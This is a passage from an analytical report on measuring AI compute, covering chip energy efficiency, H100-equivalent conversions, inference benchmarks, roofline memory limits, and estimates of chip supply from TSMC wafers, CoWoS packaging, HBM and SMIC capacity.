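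Drawing random values from each range many times gave a central estimate of 4.7e15 four-bit FLOP per joule. To compare this with the H100, the paper assumes that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This gives 2.9e14 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, about 207 times the H100's 1.4e12. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, the industry would take about 16 years from the H100 to get there.

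The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about five in either direction, which puts the remaining improvement anywhere from about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold and the time needed at 11 to 21 years. Even this range depends on optimistic assumptions. The wire estimate mainly covers wires inside the arithmetic units, but by the paper's figures, fetching a single bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), more than 30 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. Real workloads would fall well short of the limit unless memory also became much more efficient.

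The conversion between formats, which assumes that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, also seems too simple. At 1,800 watts, Rubin could improve about 130-fold at 16 bits before reaching the limit, but about 240-fold at 4 bits. If the assumption held, the two figures would match. The limit does not apply to designs that abandon conventional digital logic, such as reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat.

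### Useful work per joule

FLOP/s per watt measures arithmetic, but customers of an AI service pay for its output. For language models, the usual measure of output per unit of energy is tokens per joule. Companies often state it as tokens per second per megawatt, and a million tokens per second per megawatt equals one token per joule.

Recent chips have improved much faster by this measure than in peak arithmetic. Nvidia puts the gain from the GB200 to Rubin at up to tenfold on Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model. In the example above, peak 8-bit capacity per gigawatt rose about twofold from the GB300 to Rubin. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, has reported ten times as many tokens per megawatt on working Rubin hardware. Faster memory, faster links between chips and better software account for much of the difference.

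Such gains vary with the test. In *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, Nvidia puts the GB300's advantage over the H100's generation at up to 25-fold on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, but only up to tenfold on Kimi K2.6. Software alone improved efficiency on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in one month. A tokens-per-joule figure therefore means little without the model, the date and the speed at which each user receives an answer.

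Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, designed a test to control for some of this. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (June 2026) reports how many coding agents a system can serve at once per megawatt. The company recorded agents fixing problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 turns. Requests averaged about 27,000 tokens, mostly earlier work and tool output. The benchmark replays these sessions on the hardware being tested, and the first results used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

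A system passes only if its agents get answers quickly enough. At the easiest level, three quarters of requests must receive at least 20 tokens per second, and 95 percent must receive their first token within 10 seconds. The hardest level requires 180 tokens per second and a first token within 3 seconds. The benchmark doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then searches for the largest number the system can sustain. It divides this number by the power the chips and their memory used during the test.

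Agents per megawatt is therefore a chip-level measure. If 500 agents ran on chips drawing a total of 100 kilowatts, the score would be 5,000 agents per megawatt. With the GB200 overheads in the first table, a facility would serve only about 2,000 agents per megawatt. The score also excludes the power used by the switches that link the 72 chips in a rack, although Artificial Analysis credits rack-scale designs with part of the gain.

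Nvidia's latest systems, the B300 and GB300, led the first results. Nvidia tuned and submitted their configurations, which Artificial Analysis then ran and verified. Artificial Analysis built the configurations for Nvidia's older H200 and AMD's MI355X itself, and warned that those chips may have more room to improve. The ranking therefore partly reflects how much effort went into tuning each system. The benchmark is still better evidence than a vendor's own chart, because Artificial Analysis keeps the test sessions private, checks that faster settings do not reduce accuracy and publishes every configuration.

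### Nvidia's 60 percent figure

*Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, October 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that AI data centers put only about 60 percent of their power into AI work. In Nvidia's example of a 100-megawatt site, cooling and other facility overheads use 20 megawatts, losses in the racks take 10, and failures, restarts and saving backups of training runs account for another 10, leaving 60 for AI work.

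Nvidia calls this split "representative" but does not identify the sites behind it, and it uses the figure to sell MaxLPS. The first part of the split is plausible, because 20 megawatts of overhead implies a PUE of 1.25. Failures cause a different kind of loss, because chips that repeat work after a crash still draw power. The 60 percent covers whole servers, so it does not conflict with Epoch AI's estimate that the chips alone take 41 percent of facility power. Neither figure includes the gap between a chip's peak speed and the speed it achieves on a real job.

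### Why companies announce gigawatts

Companies now describe many compute deals in gigawatts, mainly because sites with power have become hard to find. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told an investor conference in September 2026 that the company tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell" (the building) in the world, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. When power is the limit, a site's revenue depends on how much output it gets from each watt, as Huang argued on Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This argument also helps Nvidia sell new chips, because a customer who cannot get more power can still raise output by replacing old ones.

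The gigawatt also suits long contracts, because a company that signs a deal for 2029 can reserve the land and the grid connection even if it doesn't yet know which chips it will buy. Until it chooses the chips, outsiders cannot tell how much compute the deal will provide. At the ratios in the one-gigawatt example, Stargate's 9 gigawatts would power about 5 million H100e if OpenAI filled the sites with H100s and about 17 million if it used Rubin chips. Newer chips released before 2029 would probably raise the total further.

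The compute a site gets from each watt of capacity depends on load as well as chip generation. A site that runs 80 percent of the time does a fifth less work than one that runs constantly, and a site waiting for chips does none. It is rarely clear whether a deal's headline figure refers to IT power or facility power, which differ by 20 to 40 percent under Epoch AI's usual assumptions.

The number of chips in a data center depends partly on what they are used for. Nvidia tells customers that racks used mainly for training draw more power on average than racks used for inference, so a site that starts with training can run fewer of them. The operator can add racks later, as the work shifts to inference, without increasing the site's power. Outsiders often do not know which company is using a data center, because AI developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes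 that the terms for any particular site are often secret.

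## What does a count of chips measure?

Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total compute shipped doubled. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts third-quarter shipments at roughly 800,000 chips, with the combined peak speed of 2 million Nvidia H100s. The average TPU's peak speed rose from about 2.1 H100s to about 2.5 because Google had moved to more powerful versions. One of them may be the TPU 8i, which Broadcom began shipping in its fiscal third quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

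Comparisons between companies can be off by much more. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2023, Google received about 388,000 of its small TPU v5e chips and Nvidia sold about 422,000 H100s. The counts are similar, but the TPUs had less than a fifth of the H100s' peak speed.

Companies do not agree on what one chip is. Each Nvidia Blackwell GPU contains two dies in one package. When Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, he was counting dies, as Epoch AI points out, so customers had received about 3 million of what they would call GPUs.

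### Restating chips as H100s

Analysts convert chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing peak speeds:

H100e = number of chips × (peak FLOP/s of the chip ÷ peak FLOP/s of an H100)

Both speeds must be for the same number format. The conversions in Epoch AI's sales estimates match 8-bit speeds, at which an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. The A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, reaches 624 trillion, so it counts as 0.32 H100e. The table shows the conversion for five chips, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of units and H100e.

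| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips needed to match 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 669,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 | 504,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 317,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 108,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 76,000 |

How many H100s a chip equals depends on the number format. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B300 at 13,500 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits, and its 8-bit speed is about 4,500 trillion. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so it handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. A B300 therefore equals about 2.3 H100s at 8 bits and 6.8 at 4 bits. The ratio is 3.4 under total processing performance (TPP), the speed-times-bits measure that US export rules use. Epoch AI uses TPP for its performance-per-dollar scores but 8-bit speed for its sales totals. A million B300s would count as 3.4 million H100 equivalents by TPP and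 2.3 million by 8-bit speed.

The gap is similar for Nvidia's newest chip, the Rubin, which is worth 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but only about 4 at 16 bits. Choosing the format that people actually use does not fully solve the problem, because one job can mix formats. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an estimate of how much text the world's chips could generate, assumes chips use 4-bit numbers for a model's parameters and 8-bit numbers for attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier text.

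H100e also measures only a chip's arithmetic speed. Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100. IFP, a US think tank, explains that the two chips contain the same logic die, which does the arithmetic, but the H200 has more advanced memory, in six stacks instead of five.

### How many AI chips the world has

*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's chips made up more than 60 percent of the total, and Google's and Amazon's made up most of the rest. The article puts the chips' total power needs at over 10 gigawatts. That appears to be the rated power of the chips alone, since Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts for the end of 2025 includes servers, cooling and other overheads.

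A later Epoch AI estimate implies a higher total for the end of 2025. *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips and puts them at roughly 40 percent of world supply, measured in FLOP/s. At 2.3 to 2.5 H100e per chip, world supply would be about 20 million H100e. If it then grew 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of quarterly sales, it reached about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. This extrapolation is rough because the stock of chips can grow at a different rate from sales.

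Epoch AI's best-known growth figure, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, is a trend fitted to the amount of compute that companies sold each quarter, as Emberson describes in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Its 90 percent interval is 2.7 to 4.1. The figure is often quoted as the growth of the world's installed compute, which is a different quantity.

Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers. The old and new figures agree, since one year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages 3.3-fold a year. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests they may reflect a lull before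 Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Nvidia has published sales figures that can be used to check part of the total. Huang said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The model's Blackwell figure is about 15 percent too low, but its Hopper figure is too high, so its total in H100e is only about 7 percent below Nvidia's.

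The estimates for other companies are less certain. For the last quarter of 2023, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for H100 sales runs from 356,000 to 501,000, while its interval for the TPU v5e runs from 289,000 to 507,000. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on outside analysts' estimates, so it tells readers not to take its Huawei intervals too literally.

### Chips sold and chips in use

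The delay between buying chips and running them matters more when sales are growing quickly. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all the compute ever sold. If each chip started running three months after it was sold, the compute in use would be about a fifth less than the compute sold. With a six-month delay, it would be more than a third less.

Accounting dates can also make the count too low. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin chips by October 2026, but it had not recorded any revenue from them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. An estimate based on Nvidia's published revenue would have missed any Rubin chips that customers already had.

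Retirement has a smaller effect. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips typically last three to six years, and it leaves out Nvidia chips sold before 2022 because they make up so little of the total. If every chip lasted only three years, everything sold in 2022 and 2023 would be out of use by the end of 2026. By Epoch AI's estimates, those chips add up to about 1.6 million H100e, or about 4 percent of a stock of 40 million. The loss would look larger in units, because the chips sold in those years include about 900,000 A100s and more than 800,000 of the small TPU v5e.

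Retirement would matter more if sales stopped growing. If owners replaced each chip after three years and kept the total constant, they would retire a third of the stock each year.

### Peak speed and useful work

Utilization, the share of peak FLOP/s that a chip achieves on a real job, is typically 35 to 50 percent in well-tuned training runs and can fall to 10 or 20 percent in poorly tuned ones. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. The cloud company CoreWeave reports more than 50 percent on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

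A company with 1 million H100e running at 50 percent therefore trains about as fast as one with 1.4 million running at 35 percent. The difference in percentages comes partly from the engineers and software, and partly from how well the model suits the chip. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model designed for Hopper GPUs may not make full use of AMD's chips, or even of Nvidia's own Blackwell generation. Google sells a rival chip, so it benefits from making this point, but the same problem affects models that Google tunes for TPUs.

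### Whether arithmetic or memory sets the speed

Engineers use the roofline model to work out which part of a chip holds back a particular job. It compares the time a chip needs for the arithmetic with the time it needs to move the data. Both can happen at once, so the job takes about as long as the slower of the two:

Time = the larger of (FLOP needed ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

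At 8-bit precision, an H100 has to perform about 590 operations on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units fully busy, and some jobs perform far fewer.

Suppose one H100 runs a language model with 70 billion parameters and stores each parameter in one byte. The parameters take up 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. To write one token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations, two for each parameter. Reading takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip can write at most 48 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

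The balance reverses when the model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill. The chip can process all the tokens of the prompt together, so it reads the parameters only once. A prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 0.57 seconds of arithmetic but only 0.02 seconds of reading parameters. Writing the answer, called decoding, is slow because each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the parameters again for every token.

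Servers reduce the waste by answering many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for each user. But each user also needs a cache, which holds the model's record of the conversation so far. The chip must keep this cache in memory and reread it for each token. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, with the cache stored at 8 bits, the cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes about 1.3 gigabytes. The H100 has 10 gigabytes to spare, enough for seven such conversations.

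An H200 has the same peak speed but 141 gigabytes of memory, so it has room for 54 users. It also reads that memory faster, at 4.8 trillion bytes per second.

| Job | Arithmetic time | Memory time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 reads an 8,000-token prompt | 570 ms | 21 ms | 14,000 (read) |
| H100 writes one token for 1 user | 0.07 ms | 21 ms | 47 |
| H100 writes one token for each of 7 users | 0.5 ms | 24 ms | 300 |
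| H200 writes one token for each of 54 users | 4 ms | 29 ms | 1,800 |

The H200 produces about six times as much text as the H100, although both count as one H100e. Most of the gain comes from its larger memory, which lets it serve more users, and the rest from its higher bandwidth. These figures are upper limits because they leave out the memory that the software needs and the arithmetic for attention, which would add as much as 15 percent to the second column. With shorter conversations or more H100s working together, the gap between the chips would be much smaller.

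Prefill and decoding strain different parts of a chip, so operators can get more from the same hardware by combining them. With chunked prefill, a chip waiting for memory during decoding uses its idle arithmetic units to start processing another user's prompt. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Nvidia has also designed chips for only one stage. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) gives the Rubin CPX as an example and finds that AI agents differ widely in how much arithmetic they need for each byte of bandwidth and memory. None of these changes alters a chip's peak FLOP/s.

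### How much text the same chips can generate

Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, memory bandwidth limits the rack's output until about 870 people are using it at once, and arithmetic speed limits it beyond that. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the switch happens at about 130 users. Whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed limits output therefore depends on the traffic as well as the chip.

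Epoch AI estimated how far real systems fall short of this ideal by fitting its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related language model, on Nvidia GPUs. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes time spent moving data between chips, which Epoch AI's model does not treat separately. These losses cut the rack's estimated output from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

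Epoch AI then scaled the estimate up to all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025. Together, these chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on the length of the requests. The low end is for long conversations, which are typical of coding agents. The chips and their peak FLOP/s are the same across this 40-fold range.

How much a set of chips can produce also depends on how quickly users need their answers. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results for a Vera Rubin system that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, published in November 2026. With 1,536 requests running at once, the system generated about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 for each request. With five requests, it generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each. The system therefore produced 61 times as much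 text with the larger number of requests, but each user received it at a fifth of the speed.

### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for some of these differences. The index compares chips by how well they run trained models, based on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. It scores chips in GB300-equivalents instead of H100-equivalents (Nexithon Technologies).

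Communication between chips matters because large models do not fit on one chip. According to SemiAnalysis' specifications, eight H100s in a server share 640 gigabytes of memory, and each chip can send data to the others at 450 billion bytes per second, less than a seventh of the speed at which it reads its own memory. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits needs 1,000 gigabytes, so it would have to be split between servers, which are connected by slower links. The same model fits easily in a rack of 72 GB300s. Counting FLOP/s leaves out this advantage.

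In Epoch AI's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined this index with chip sales data and estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per H100e therefore rose by nearly 80 percent. A count of H100e would have missed more than half of the growth in the number of agents the world could run.

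Epoch AI's earlier model produced a different result. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and compute 3.4-fold, but that the amount of text the world's chips could generate was growing at about the same rate as compute, for both long and short prompts. The two estimates probably differ partly because the earlier model did not treat communication between chips separately, and partly because they cover different periods. The 4.6-fold figure is the better guide to agents because Li built the index for this kind of comparison, but it covers only one year, and that rate of growth may not continue.

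An index also has to assume a typical workload. If developers moved to smaller models or shorter conversations, memory and communication would matter less, and the same chips could rank differently. H100e avoids this problem because peak FLOP/s does not depend on the workload, which also makes H100e easier to check against a specification sheet.

### The B300's twelvefold lead

Measured results can differ from peak speed by even more than the index suggests. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public set of benchmarks that tests AI chips on real models. In its *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*, a B300 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. The test replayed long AI agent sessions, with up to 256,000 tokens of context, on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters.

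SemiAnalysis points out that the B300 in this comparison is a newer chip than the H100 and also ran the model at 4 bits instead of 8. The B300's peak speed at 4 bits is 6.8 times the H100's at 8 bits, and by Epoch AI's estimates it costs about 1.7 times as much. Based on peak speed alone, the gain per dollar would be about four times, not 12. The remaining factor of three probably comes mostly from memory, networking and software. This split is approximate because SemiAnalysis compares operating costs, while Epoch AI estimates purchase prices.

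The mixed comparison is the useful one for an operator deciding what to buy, since customers can run 4-bit models on a B300 and will want to. It is misleading as a measure of progress in hardware, because part of the gain depends on the model still working well with less precise numbers. The workload also favors the newer chip. SemiAnalysis explains that in long sessions the caches fill the fast memory beside the chips, and operators have to move some of the cached data to slower storage. This happens less often with a B300, which has more than three times the memory of an H100.

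In another test, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* compared the B300 with its predecessor, the B200, on DeepSeek V4 Pro in mid-2026. When each user received 75 tokens per second, the B300 generated 247 tokens per second and the B200 generated 255, although the B300's peak speed at 4 bits is 50 percent higher. The B300 was ahead when each user received 100 tokens per second. The two chips ran different software, which may explain why the B200 kept up.

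### Chips that do not fit the common units

Some critics argue that no single unit can work as chip designs become more varied. Groq and Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole wafer, build fast memory into the chip itself instead of using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside most AI chips. Groq's latest chip can move 150 trillion bytes per second, about 45 times as much as an H100, but its HBM bandwidth is zero. Other companies, such as Etched and Taalas, build the structure of particular AI models into their circuits, so their operations do not correspond neatly to a GPU's FLOP. The critics propose a separate model for each type of chip, based on whatever limits that design.

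Analysts can fix the memory problem simply by counting bandwidth from whichever memory the chip uses. The roofline model then works as before, but capacity becomes the main difficulty. Groq's chip holds about half a gigabyte, so the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above would need at least 140 of them. Together they could read all the parameters in a few millionths of a second, so the links between the chips would probably limit the speed instead. An analyst would therefore also need to know each chip's capacity and the speed of its links.

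Hard-wired chips are a more serious problem. An analyst could rate such a chip by the FLOP that a GPU would need to generate the same text. A hard-wired chip that wrote 1,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model would then count as 140 trillion useful FLOP/s. But the chip could not train that model or run a very different one. Including it in a world total in H100e would treat it as far more flexible than it is, and leaving it out would ignore real output. Separate totals for training and for running models would solve most of this problem.

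For now, the argument matters more for forecasts than for estimates of today's stock. Epoch AI's sales data cover Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Google, Huawei and Nvidia, whose main AI chips almost all use HBM. The data leave out Cerebras. But unusual designs are spreading. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Cerebras now runs models for OpenAI and that Nvidia took over Groq's team in a $20 billion deal. If Nvidia sells many chips based on Groq's design, Epoch AI will have to separate that revenue from GPU sales. Otherwise its method, which divides revenue by the average price of a GPU, would count GPUs that were never sold.

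Testing different chips on the same tasks is another way to compare them. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London that runs AI agents on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Tenstorrent. It measures cost, speed and accuracy, and includes the time an agent spends waiting for its tools. The team reports that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same". A benchmark like this can compare a hard-wired chip with a GPU if both run the same model. To turn the results into a national or worldwide total, an analyst would still have to choose one workload and estimate how many chips of each type are in use.

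## Can compute be tracked from fabs and memory plants?

Most of the chip counts in the previous section start from company revenue. Analysts can also start from factory output, estimating how many wafers and memory stacks the industry produces and how many finished chips these could make. Few companies make these parts. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic wafers, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) outside China.

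### From a wafer to a finished chip

Production begins with a wafer start, when a fab puts a blank wafer into its line. Weeks later, after the logic dies pass testing, a packaging plant mounts them beside stacks of HBM on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring. Nearly all high-end AI chips use TSMC's version of this step, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Analysts measure CoWoS capacity in wafers too, but these wafers carry interposers instead of processors.

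The compute that one logic wafer provides is:

H100e per wafer = candidate dies × die yield × packaging yield × H100e per die

Candidate dies are the whole dies that fit on the wafer. A common approximation is π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the H100's 814-square-millimetre die on a 300-millimetre wafer with an unusable 3-millimetre edge, the formula gives 83 − 23, or about 60 candidates.

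Epoch AI puts die yield, the share of dies that pass testing, at 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) gives a packaging yield that the table rounds to 98 percent.

| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | H100e per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 29 | 3,400 |
| 85% | 51 | 50 | 2,000 |

A fab at the higher yield gets 70 percent more compute from the same wafers.

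The chip's design matters even more. At 8 bits, each of the two H100-sized dies in a B300 provides about 1.15 H100e, and each of the two main dies in a Rubin chip provides 4.4 H100e. Rubin needs some extra silicon for separate connection dies, but a wafer of Rubin dies still provides more than three times the 8-bit compute of a wafer of B300 dies at the same yield.

### What the factories can make

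TSMC publishes its revenue from each manufacturing process but not the number of wafers it makes with each. Process names such as "5 nanometre" and "3 nanometre" label generations and no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip. The H100 and B300 use versions of the 5 nm process, and Rubin uses 3 nm.

Epoch AI estimates wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by a typical wafer price. In the last quarter of 2025, $8.0 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 per wafer implies 400,000 wafers, and $10.1 billion of 5 nm revenue at $17,500 implies 576,000. SemiAnalysis put the 3 nm figure at about 385,000. The prices are estimates, and Epoch AI's range of $17,000 to $22,000 for a 3 nm wafer would give 364,000 to 471,000 wafers.

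Capacity has grown since. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's earnings call, reports that the company's total revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that 3 nm accounted for 33 percent of its wafer revenue. If all of TSMC's revenue came from wafers, it sold at most about 770,000 wafers at 3 nm that quarter, at the same $20,000 price. If TSMC has raised its prices, the true number is lower.

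TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity either, so estimates rely on industry reports. Epoch AI estimates 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025. Forecasts for 2026 vary widely. Epoch AI estimates 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of the year, while the investment bank Mizuho raised its forecast to 140,000 from 120,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026).

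The usual measure of HBM is sales in dollars. Micron put the world market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To estimate a single quarter, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by its share of the market. For example, if SK Hynix earned $6 billion from HBM and had 60 percent of the market, the whole market would be $10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that HBM sales rose from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion a year later. It trusts the annual totals more than the quarterly ones, because suppliers rarely report HBM revenue separately and analysts disagree about market shares.

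The dollar value of HBM sales also depends on both price and quantity. Epoch AI reports that HBM prices spiked in early 2026, so growth in sales that year will overstate growth in the amount of memory the plants made.

Measuring bandwidth avoids the price problem. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, equal to about 21 million H100s, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. It multiplied each quarter's shipments of each chip by that chip's bandwidth. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, though the H200 has faster memory. Epoch AI modelled the switch between them as a gradual curve, fitted to six public clues such as reports of when H200 production began. Other assumptions about chip versions gave growth of 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Because the calculation starts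 from chip sales, it shows how much memory reached customers but cannot be used to check the sales figures independently.

### The scarcest part sets the total

A finished chip needs logic, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of them limits output:

Chips = the smallest of (chips the logic wafers allow, chips the packaging allows, chips the HBM allows)

The table applies this to the last quarter of 2025, assuming that the whole world supply of each part went into B300s, with a die yield of 70 percent and a packaging yield of 97 percent. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, priced at $15 per gigabyte, a figure Epoch AI uses in its work on China. The number of interposers per wafer is based on the same geometry as before, with two 800-square-millimetre dies and eight memory stacks of 121 square millimetres each.

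| Part | Supply in the quarter | Supply needed | B300s it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm logic wafers | 640,000 | 1 wafer for 20 chips | 13 million |
| CoWoS wafers | about 200,000 | 1 wafer for 13 chips | 2.6 million |
| HBM | $11.2 billion | $4,450 per chip | 2.5 million |

Packaging and memory would each have limited output to about a fifth of what the logic wafers allowed. The two limits are close partly by chance, because if HBM had cost $12 per gigabyte, there would have been enough for 3.1 million chips.

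The shares that AI companies bought show the same pattern. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers. In its later quarterly model, the shares are about 90 percent of HBM, 87 percent of CoWoS and 10 percent of logic. The estimates differ mainly because the two versions date production and treat unsold stock differently.

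The scarcest part has shifted from CoWoS packaging to HBM. According to Epoch AI's quarterly model, the four companies used 98 to 99 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, but their share fell to between 83 and 86 percent after TSMC expanded. On memory, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that chips such as the B300 carry far more than their predecessors, and that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

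By mid-2026 packaging was short again. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found that shortages had spread to 3 nm wafers and to packaging materials and equipment. An analyst who tracked only one of these inputs would have overestimated output in some years.

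### Chips that factories made but nobody sold

Parts are also made weeks before the finished chips ship. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the chip ships and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before. On these assumptions, about 75% of the logic wafers in the chips shipped in one quarter were finished in the previous quarter.

Some chips take much longer to reach a customer, or never do. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. These chips used wafers, packaging and memory in 2024 and 2025 without adding to sales in those years. A count from the factories therefore gives an upper limit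 on the number of chips in use.

The two methods can check each other. Epoch AI uses the four companies' chip sales and inventories to estimate how much packaging they needed, then compares that with reported CoWoS capacity. If its sales estimates for early 2025 had been 10 percent higher, the companies would have needed more packaging than TSMC apparently had. The 99 percent result also left almost no capacity for TSMC's other packaging customers, so the capacity figure may be slightly too low or the sales figures slightly too high.

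### China's logic wafers

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of the country's advanced logic chips but does not publish its capacity at 7 nm and below. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a much lower figure from Nikkei, whose sources put the whole country's output below 20,000 in February 2026 and the goal at 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the gap may arise because SemiAnalysis estimates capacity, while Nikkei's sources describe actual output.

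A second manufacturer, Hua Hong, adds little so far. It may reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026).

Analysts then need a yield. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question*, for example, bases its estimate of Chinese compute on SMIC's wafer capacity, die yield and FLOP/s per die. SMIC's yields are secret, but a simple model relates them to die size:

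Die yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of these dies work, SMIC has about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. This is probably why Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chip uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, instead of two of about 665 like its predecessor, the 910C. At the same defect rate, the smaller dies would raise yield from about 18 percent to 35 percent.

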